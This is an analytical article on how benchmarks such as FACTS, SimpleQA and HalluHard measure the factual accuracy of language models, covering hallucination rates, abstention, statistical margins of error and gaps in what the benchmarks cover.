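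Part of GPT-5 mini's drop is due to unanswered questions, since it declined to answer 67.6% of the memory questions and GPT-5 declined only 13.3%. Flash declined just 5.1% and got about a third of its attempts right, so refusals don't explain its drop. The gaps would probably be smaller on everyday questions, since this part of FACTS kept only hard ones.

### More guessing after a training change

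In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. It compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025).

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
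| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 and about twice as many wrong ones. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions, as seems natural, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left only 8%. The additional attempts added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones, so accuracy on attempted questions fell from about 75% to 64%.

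OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones, but that more research is needed to understand the cause. It attributes o4-mini's poor result to the model's small size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, doubted that the results deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA. This is a fair complaint, since outsiders can't judge the questions, or calculate a margin of error without knowing how many there are. But the error rate also rose on SimpleQA, from 44% to 51% on more than 4,000 questions. OpenAI calls this effect minor, though it is much too large to be chance.

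A developer who tracked only accuracy would have recorded o3 as an improvement on both tests. Tracking only accuracy can also hide progress. Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with a later small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy fell from 24% to 22%, but wrong answers fell from 75% to 26% because the newer model abstained on 52% of the questions instead of 1%.

The suites also show differences in caution between developers' models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI reported that Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions but hallucinated more. Claude's accuracy on the questions it did attempt was still low.

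### Gains on one task and losses on another

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro came first in December 2025 with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the announcement of the results, reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor when using web search and 35% fewer when answering from memory.

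When the newer model was given documents to work from, its accuracy was 69.0%, down from 74.2% for the older model, or about a fifth more failed responses. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the graders for this part are weak and may have reacted to a change in style. A company that switched to the newer model for summarising documents might have ended up with more unsupported claims, despite the model's higher overall score.

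GPT-5.1 is a more puzzling case. It scored 49.4 overall, more than 12 points below GPT-5, the model it followed.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From a document | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| About an image | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| From memory | 55.8 | 43.2 |
| With web search | 77.7 | 62.4 |
| Memory questions declined | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| Memory attempts that were right | 64.3% | 48.7% |
| Average searches per question | 4.28 | 3.34 |

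Cheng and colleagues don't explain the fall. Greater caution can't be the reason on the memory questions, because GPT-5.1 declined slightly fewer of them and got far more of its attempts wrong. It also searched less. I'd expect these results from a model that put less effort into each question, perhaps because it ran at a lower reasoning setting, but a change in the model itself could produce the same numbers.

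Other tests give conflicting results on whether GPT-5.1 is more factually reliable than GPT-5. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.1 second in November 2025, well ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests apparently showed a small decline. AIGazine, an AI news site, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 as showing that 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Those figures are for the "Thinking" versions, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

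A developer who saw a drop like this would want to rerun both models with identical settings before changing any training, in case the drop came from a mistake in the setup. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and 19 days later corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, the test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### How small a change can a suite detect?

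The questions in a suite are a sample of all the questions it could have asked, so a model can do a little better or worse simply because of which ones it got. If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 55% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two models' scores is about 1.4 times as large, because both scores are uncertain.

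| Questions | Margin on one score of 55% | Margin on the difference between two such scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |
| 4,326 (SimpleQA) | ±1.5 | ±2.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A small suite can therefore catch a large drop in accuracy but not a gradual decline. A model that lost one point of accuracy at each of five successive updates could pass every comparison with the previous version. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would help catch this decline.

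Anthropic uses a test called 100Q-Hard, which presumably has 100 questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 41% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.2%. With 100 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 14 points, so Mythos Preview's 19-point lead over Opus exceeds it, but the gap between Opus and Sonnet is far too small to be meaningful. Asking each question several times would make the scores steadier, but it wouldn't make the 100 questions more representative.

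OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a less clear result. Between the August 15 and October 3 versions, SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all 4,326 questions, the margin of error on each difference is about 2.1 points, so the fall in accuracy is just inside the margin and the rise in hallucinations is just outside it. Since OpenAI rounded the figures to whole percentages, either change could be up to one point larger or smaller. I would investigate further before concluding that the model got worse.

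### Comparing answers question by question

The margins on differences in the table above don't account for the fact that both models answered the same questions. Much of the luck in a score comes from whether the sample of questions was easy or hard, and this affects two versions of a model in much the same way. A paired comparison removes that shared luck by using only the questions on which the two versions got different results.

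Suppose an old version gets 550 of 1,000 questions right and a new one gets 520. Here are two ways that could happen.

| | Both right | Only old right | Only new right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 510 | 40 | 10 | 440 |
| Case B | 400 | 150 | 120 | 330 |

The drop is three points in both cases. Write b for the number of questions that only the old version got right and c for the number that only the new one did. The margin on the difference is

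±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin is about ±1.4 points in case A and ±3.2 points in case B. The new version is almost certainly worse in case A, but in case B the two versions disagree so often that a three-point drop could be chance. A developer who looked only at the totals would get a margin of ±4.4 points in both cases and would dismiss a real loss in case A.

In Case A, the developer also gets a list of 40 questions to read. If 30 of them ask for dates, or come from one field that the new training data neglected, that pattern is a much better clue to the cause than the three-point drop. Some of the 40 may be on the list only because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change without any change to the model.

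Developers who watch many tests should also expect false alarms. If Olmo 3's 43 development tasks were independent, a significance test at the 95% confidence level would flag about two of them even if the new version were no different from the old one.

### Why near-duplicates hurt

The formulas assume that a model is just as likely to get a question right whether it got the previous one right or wrong. Near-duplicate questions break that assumption. If a model has learned a list of Colombian towns' founding dates, it will probably get many questions about the list right, so the tenth such question adds little information.

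For a test with equal groups of m related questions, the standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 1,000 questions in 200 groups of five and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples. The test is then only as precise as one with 333 unrelated questions, and the margin of error at 55% accuracy grows from 3.1 to 5.3 points.

Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA. If a model got either all of them right or all of them wrong, this group alone would double SimpleQA's margin of error at around 50% accuracy, from 1.5 points to about 3.1. A test of roughly 1,000 unrelated questions would be as precise. Real models will know some of the answers and miss others, so the actual increase is smaller.

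Pairing doesn't fix this. If a training change teaches the model that list, the new version answers dozens more questions correctly, and the paired formula counts each as separate evidence of progress. A developer can avoid the problem by removing near-duplicates or counting each group as one unit when calculating the margin.

### Can a bad score block a release?

OpenAI has changed how it tests factuality before release since the o3 card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. It says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings, and presents the results in a chart.

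Testing on flagged conversations is a good way to check whether known mistakes have gone away, and it's closer to real use than trivia. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that had already gone wrong. This choice may also make a new model look better than it is. If some of the flagged conversations were with GPT-5.6 Sol, the test was selected partly for Sol's mistakes, as in adversarial selection. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which earlier models the users were talking to.

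Anthropic treats factuality as part of honesty, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists among its safety evaluations. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported factuality results that included 60.1% on 100Q-Hard, 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. It also reported results on a multilingual test built from facts that had appeared on Wikipedia in only one language.

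Google's recent model cards put less emphasis on factuality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists coding, knowledge work and scientific reasoning among the areas evaluated, but not factuality. The lists in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, also from Google DeepMind, don't include it either. These are short summaries, so they don't show that Google skipped factuality tests, and the company has published factuality results elsewhere.

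It's much less clear what happens when a score is bad. OpenAI has said it uses its safety evaluations, which include hallucination tests, as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment", NBC Miami reported in 2025. Some of its other tests have more formal consequences. Before OpenAI released o3, an internal advisory group checked whether the model had reached a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, but factuality isn't one of those categories. The Astra card describes "blocking" evaluations that OpenAI introduced before making Astra models available more widely inside the company, but these concern alignment, such as whether a model respects restrictions. The card's section on hallucinations sets no pass mark.

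A worse factuality result doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released o3 after PersonQA had shown the rise in wrong answers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 after the pre-deployment evaluations described in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Opus 5 is more prone to hallucinations than the company's more expensive Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Both decisions are defensible, since o3 also gave more right answers and Opus 5 costs less. Developers may well have private limits beyond which they would hold a model back, but if a company never says what score would be too low, outsiders can't check whether it kept to its own standard.

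### Tests that application developers repeat

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has the narrower question of whether its own chatbot still gives correct answers about, say, its refund policy. The company controls three things that can make those answers wrong: the model, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and the document store (the files the chatbot searches before answering). It can check each one with a fixed set of questions and reference answers, provided it changes one thing at a time and keeps the same grader.

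Promptfoo is a tool that automates such tests. According to its documentation, *Evaluating factuality*, the developer writes a file with questions, reference answers and a list of models. The tool sends every question to every model, and a grader, GPT-5 by default, puts each response into one of five categories. A response fails only if it contradicts the reference answer. The other four categories are for responses that contain less than the reference answer, more than it or the same details, and for those that differ in a way that doesn't matter.

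Promptfoo's default is suited to catching a chatbot that suddenly names the wrong refund period, but it is weaker against invented details. In Promptfoo's example, the reference answer says that Paris is the capital of France, and the response adds that it has been the capital since 987. The date doesn't contradict the reference, so the response can pass whether or not the date is right.

A developer can give responses with added information a lower score, such as 0.8 instead of 1. But the tool counts any score above zero as a pass, so this changes how models rank without changing how many responses pass. Setting the score to zero would fail responses with invented details, but also every response that added something true. For important facts, it's probably better to write a longer reference answer that includes the details a model is likely to get wrong.

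## Which facts do the suites leave out?

A factuality suite can only catch errors on the kinds of question it contains, and the rules that make answers easy to mark limit what those questions can be about. Wei and colleagues found that dates, people, numbers and places make up 82% of SimpleQA's answers. SimpleQA has little room for questions about why a bank failed or how a vaccine works, because the answers don't fit in a few words.

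### One indisputable answer

Question writers throw out questions that have two defensible answers, because the grader would mark some correct responses wrong. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the year Zhu Qizhen took the throne of China, which he did twice, in 1435 and 1457.

Writers can sometimes fix a question that has several correct answers by requiring all of them. The white background of the South Korean flag stands for brightness, purity and national spirit, so the question in *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) requires all three. This works when the answers form a short, fixed list, but not when experts disagree about the answer, as they do about the causes of the First World War or whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A model could therefore present one side of such a dispute as settled fact without losing points on SimpleQA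 or FACTS Parametric.

FACTS Grounding, which tests answers from a supplied document, has a similar limit. Its documents include medical, legal and financial texts, but Cheng and colleagues told the question writers to avoid questions that need expert knowledge, mathematical reasoning or a judgment about what the author intended, so a good score on the medical documents doesn't show that a model can handle the questions a doctor would ask about them.

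### Answers that don't change

SimpleQA includes only questions that could be answered by the end of 2023 and whose answers don't change over time. That rules out current office holders, prices, tax rates and most questions about current law. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that FACTS also leaves out fast-changing information, as well as video and some uses of tools, such as querying a database of facts. A model trained on nothing later than 2023 could in principle get every SimpleQA question right, so developers can't use the score to tell whether new training data has brought a model up to date.

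For a question about who holds a post, the right answer depends on when somebody asks. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

a(φ, t) = hᵢ when startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

Here φ is the fact in question, t is the time of asking, and hᵢ is the person who held the post from startᵢ to endᵢ. With a full list of holders, a program can check whether a model named the current holder, a past one, or somebody who never held the post. SimpleQA's grades don't distinguish a past holder from somebody who never held the post.

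*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test around one event that changed thousands of facts at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. The test has 7,995 questions with answers from official tables, and it stores the old answer beside the new one for nearly all the facts that changed. Places the reform did not change serve as controls, which helps separate outdated answers from ordinary mistakes.

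At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen probed contained information about the reform. Yet 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to a plain question about an old address. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, putting the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, helped much less. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in at least 68% of their answers.

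This matters for suites limited to stable facts. FACTS Parametric allows a question about a changing fact if the question contains a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" People asking about the present often leave the date out. If models behave elsewhere as they did in Vietnam, dated questions test them where they perform best. But the evidence comes from a single event, and a past date such as 1995 may not have the same effect as a recent one.

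A suite that includes facts that change is a lot of work to maintain. Bang and colleagues found outdated reference answers even in TruthfulQA, which wasn't designed to test current affairs. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change, and maintainers could use labels like these to decide which answers to recheck and when.

### A public page, usually on Wikipedia

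Every SimpleQA answer needed a supporting web page, and Wikipedia was a source for most of the answers. The next most common source in Wei and colleagues' count was Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias of films, games and television and supported 410 answers. British university sites supported 154. FACTS Parametric requires a Wikipedia page for every answer.

These rules exclude anything that people know but haven't published, such as how a company really handles complaints, or a craft that parents teach their children by word of mouth. This gap is hard to close because the grader needs a written reference, so somebody would have to write the knowledge down first.

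Other facts are public but Wikipedia covers them thinly. Most Vietnamese wards have no article, so Phan and Nguyen had to generate passages about the new arrangements from official tables for 79% of their questions. Thin coverage can also skew a test without making it smaller. Phan and Nguyen cite an Indonesian question set that leaned towards administrative units because Wikipedia had so many short, probably bot-written articles on districts.

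The rule also means that a model with a search engine can look up almost any answer. Haas and colleagues found that models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they could use tools, and the researchers recommend the test only for measuring what models remember. The test can't show how a model behaves when a search finds nothing useful.

### Questions in Chinese and Korean

Chinese SimpleQA has 3,000 questions on 99 subtopics. A language model drafted the questions, largely from reference texts such as Wikipedia, and people checked them. He et al., at Alibaba, tested 41 models. The table pairs American models with Chinese ones that had similar F-scores in natural science.

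| Model | Natural science | Chinese culture |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 72.3 | 45.7 |
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | 70.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 62.8 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 57.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 59.3 | 47.8 |

In each pair, the Chinese model leads by 16 to 19 points on Chinese culture. With only 323 culture questions, the margin of error on these differences is about eight points, so chance probably doesn't explain them. All the questions, including the science ones, are in Chinese, so the American models seem to lack facts about China rather than skill in Chinese.

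The overall ranking also differs from SimpleQA's. Doubao rises from 12th to 2nd and GPT-4 falls from 3rd to 9th, while o1-preview comes first on both. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

People wrote KoSimpleQA's 938 questions about Korean culture from scratch. The questions range from traditional holidays to details of *I Live Alone*, a television variety show. Ko and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. With reasoning off, HCX SEED-14B did best, with 31.6% correct, while Llama 3.1-70B, which is five times larger, got 15.6%. On the English SimpleQA, in a ranking of the largest model from each family, Llama came first and HCX eighth.

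Naver led the work on KoSimpleQA and also makes HCX. But another HCX model was among the four used to screen out easy questions, which would tend to lower HCX's score. Google's Gemma 3-27B got 28.3%, so models from non-Korean developers can also do fairly well.

Ko and colleagues also translated the questions into English. HCX's correct answers fell from 31.6% to 8.5%, and the share of questions it didn't attempt rose from 6% to 45%. Qwen 3-32B's correct answers rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Testing HCX only in English would have suggested that it lacked many facts it could state in Korean.

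### Questions about public services

Most suites leave out rules on government benefits, taxes and immigration because they change too often. CitizenQuery-UK, a dataset by Majithia and colleagues, includes them. It has 22,066 question-answer pairs, which a language model wrote from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, in the style of posts on public forums such as Reddit.

Without examples to follow, the 11 models tested averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none abstained on more than 1.4% of questions. Scores varied a lot around these averages. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Judging by its interquartile range, three quarters of its answers scored at least 0.86, and the worst quarter averaged somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. A person asking about housing benefit would have trouble telling whether they had received a good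 answer or a bad one.

Some of the bad scores may come from flaws in the test. One language model wrote the reference answers, a much smaller one checked responses against them, and people reviewed only a sample of 100 pairs. Majithia and colleagues expect the reference answers to go out of date almost immediately after release and are developing a way to update them regularly.

Oddly, they also don't check the facts in responses that point out a mistaken assumption in the question without going on to answer it, or that set out opposing perspectives. They count both as abstentions. Abstentions were so rare that this barely affects the scores, but a model would get no credit for telling someone that the grant they were asking about didn't exist.

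### Questions built on a false premise

A SimpleQA question assumes something true, such as that someone received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the model only has to name the recipient. Users often start from a mistaken belief, and *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests how models respond when they do. It uses about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false. Each claim is worked into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations.

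Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. Models with reasoning switched on still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the requests were strongest.

A program can grade questions that contain false premises if the correct information is stored with each question. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives its grader the question, the false premise and the correct information, and instructs it to score a response 1 if it challenges the premise and 0 if it goes along with it. The usual suites could therefore include false premises and still be graded automatically.

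Suites that added questions with false premises would need to keep ordinary questions too, because a model can do well on false premises by doubting everything. When Sathyanathan and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen 3 8B, its accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on true ones fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. On a test where half the claims are false, reasoning would raise the model's overall accuracy by almost three points. If only 5% were false, overall accuracy would fall by six points. Reasoning improves this model's overall accuracy only when more than about 36% of the claims are false. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, improved on both kinds of claim.

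Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, also found that among methods designed to catch false premises, those that did better on false-premise questions tended to do worse on normal ones, because their fact-checking was weak and rejected true premises too. Many tests contain far more false premises than real use does, which makes these methods look better than they are.

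### True statements that mislead

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 43% of these cases, the models had picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. In about 12%, they had made up evidence. A grader with the right reference can catch made-up evidence and misrepresented facts, but a response that picks out some evidence and leaves out the rest may contain no false sentences.

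A grader can compare each statement in a response with a reference answer and find it true, but the reference can't show whether the statements mislead, because that depends on what a reader concludes from them. A model can also stay truthful by withholding useful information, which Bang and colleagues note is possible on TruthfulQA.

Some suites, such as FACTS Multimodal, catch omissions by listing in advance the essential facts a response should include. FACTS Grounding checks more loosely whether the response addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a response stating only that the company faced challenges fails, but one that gives two of the three main reasons might well pass.

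CitizenQuery-UK's score is meant to reward completeness. Let K be the number of facts in the reference answer, K′ the number of claims in the response, and S the number of those claims that the reference supports. Then

precision = S / K′

recall = min(S / K, 1)

and the score is their harmonic mean. Suppose the rules place one duty on applicants under 18 and another on those who aren't British citizens, and the user is both. A response that mentions only the first duty has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so it scores 67%. But if it states that duty twice in different words, S rises to 2 and the score to 100%, although the second duty is still missing. The formula counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover.

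*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes another approach that doesn't use a list of facts. This approach simulates conversations and uses a truth detector to classify each response as truthful, partly truthful or false. An omission can make a response partly truthful. The result then depends on how the detector determines what the model should have mentioned, which is harder to verify than a date.

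False emphasis is harder still to detect. Suppose a drug helps most patients and seriously harms a few. One response spends nine sentences on the benefits and half a sentence on the harm, and another does the reverse. Both can include every essential fact, so both would pass a rubric, even though they would leave readers with opposite impressions. To detect the difference, testers would have to ask readers what they believed after reading each response and compare that with the evidence, which none of these suites does.

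### Do factual skills go together?

These gaps would matter less if models that do well on narrow questions also did well on everything else. Wei and colleagues leave open whether this holds even for long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared the two formats on the same facts. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time, so on about a quarter of the facts the model was right in only one format.

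Cheng and colleagues don't publish correlations between the four parts of FACTS, but we can calculate them from the scores they report for 15 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| | From memory | From a document | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a document | 0.33 | | |
| About an image | 0.53 | 0.44 | |
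| With web search | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

These correlations are weak to moderate, and 15 models are too few to measure them well. The true value of the correlation measured at 0.33 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7. Many of the models also come from the same few developers, which makes the estimates even less certain. The figures don't rule out a common factual skill, but they are poor grounds for relying on one.

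Chinese SimpleQA supports the idea better. Across the 17 closed-source models in He and colleagues' results, the correlation between natural science and Chinese culture scores is about 0.75, partly because the models vary widely in ability, with GPT-3.5 the worst at both. Narrow questions can probably separate a weak model from a strong one, but they are much less useful for choosing between models of similar ability. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini and moonshot-v1-8k, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46.8 and 46.6 in natural science but 21.3 and 49.8 on Chinese culture.

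## Do good scores carry over to long answers, conversations and web search?

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. This matters because SimpleQA consists of isolated questions with answers of a few words, while most chatbot users ask for explanations, follow up on them and often let the model search the web.

### The same facts, asked alone and together

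The most direct comparison comes from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, which tested 16 small open models on the same facts in short and long answers. A language model wrote the questions from 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them very popular and half obscure. Each article had five short questions and one longer request for all five facts. The researchers checked every item by hand and found errors in about 2%.

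Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and nearly all did a little better on the short questions. The averages are close, but the two results matched on only about three quarters of the facts. Suppose a model gets 45% right in short answers and 38% in long ones, and the two results match on 75% of the facts. It must be right in both formats on 29% of the facts, only in the short answer on 16%, and only in the long answer on 9%. That 16% is more than a third of the facts the model gets right in short answers.

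Some of the matches on 75% of the facts would also be expected by chance. A model with 40% accuracy in both formats would match on 52% of the facts even if the two results were unrelated. Accuracy in short answers is therefore only moderately useful for predicting accuracy in long ones, at least for models of this size (1 to 12 billion parameters).

Accuracy in the long answers also fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers think handling several requests at once makes recall harder. Another possible cause is that the model that wrote the questions tended to put the best-known fact first. Comparing short-answer accuracy for the facts at each position would help separate the two explanations.

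Right and wrong answers came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the chance that the next was right rose to 57%, and after three wrong ones it fell to 24%. One error may have led to another, but a mixture of easy and hard topics would produce the same pattern. If models got 60% of the facts right on half the topics and 20% on the rest, and no answer influenced the next, the chance of a right answer would be 60% after four right answers and 24% after three wrong ones.

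*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found only weak evidence that errors spread within an answer. In both models tested, the accuracy of a fact was clearly linked only to that of the fact immediately before it. The paper attributes most of the loss of accuracy in longer responses to models using up their more reliable knowledge. On this account, asking for a longer biography lowers accuracy because the model has to move on from the subject's career to obscure details.

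The accuracy of a long answer therefore depends heavily on its subject. GPT-5 gets only about half of SimpleQA right from memory. Yet on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without web access, according to OpenAI figures cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). On the HalluHard test, which also asks for long answers, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%.

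### HalluHard: conversations with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an existing set that experts verified. GPT-5 mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from clinical guidelines. Half of the research papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the test covers both famous and obscure work.

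In one of the legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assault. He calls a witness to testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic said he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the testimony is admissible. A second language model then plays the user. It reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation contains three answers.

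Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim, so a grader can check open-ended answers without a stored reference answer. For each claim, the grader searches the web to check whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. The grader can open full papers, including PDFs, because the short extracts in search results often leave out the relevant passage.

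Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a response that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA deliberately leaves out questions whose answers change over time. A grader that only looked up the title would have passed the claim.

To save money, the team ran 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for software packages or functions that don't exist and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

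| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 46.0 | 77.3 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.1 | 96.9 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.9 | 95.3 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 31.7 | 71.0 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 85.1 |

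These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The 84% rate can include true statements, because a statement fails if its source is wrong or supports it only in part. For legal claims, even a citation that gives the wrong year fails. These rules make sense for lawyers, who need to be able to find the case, but they make HalluHard's rates much higher than those of a test that only checks whether a statement is true.

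The grader isn't perfect either. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a source was real, and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, so some of these decisions are hard for people too. The sample is small and doesn't cover law or medicine.

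HalluHard also has no penalty for leaving things out. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer makes for a fair comparison between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. This does stop long answers from counting more than short ones, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate by making a few safe claims and skipping the difficult part of the question.

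These results suggest that short-answer scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for this kind of work. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 by almost 46 points on the FACTS questions answered from memory. On HalluHard without search, their hallucination rates differed by less than two points, with Claude's lower. Differences in caution partly explain this, because FACTS gives no credit when a model declines to answer, while HalluHard checks only the claims a model makes.

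Caution also seems to depend on the format. In a side experiment by Fan and colleagues with 350 short questions, models abstained far more often than they did in long answers. They were more likely to abstain when the subject was invented than when it was real but obscure. For example, they tended to decline questions about "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an artwork that doesn't exist, but guess at the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. A suite that tests abstention only with invented subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

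### What web search fixes

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate on HalluHard. On research questions, it helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them correctly.

| Research questions | Bad source | Source doesn't support claim | Claims with a good source that still failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
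| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

The last column follows from the published rates. With search, 29.6% of Claude's claims failed. The source was at fault for 7.0% of all claims, and another 22.6% cited a real source that didn't support them. That 22.6% is 24% of the claims with good sources, which made up 93.0% of the total. For GPT-5.2, the figure is about half. A reader who clicked on a GPT-5.2 citation would nearly always find a real paper and might reasonably trust the answer more, even though the paper often wouldn't fully support the claim.

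Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The grader, however, could read papers that a model had cited without opening them. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from sensibly choosing sources it could read, rather than from reading more carefully.

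The rate went up with search in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law and by 3.3 points for Claude in programming. Chance could explain both increases, because even if all the claims were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points for the first and 5 for the second. These results give no sign that search helped with those tasks, but they don't show that it did harm either.

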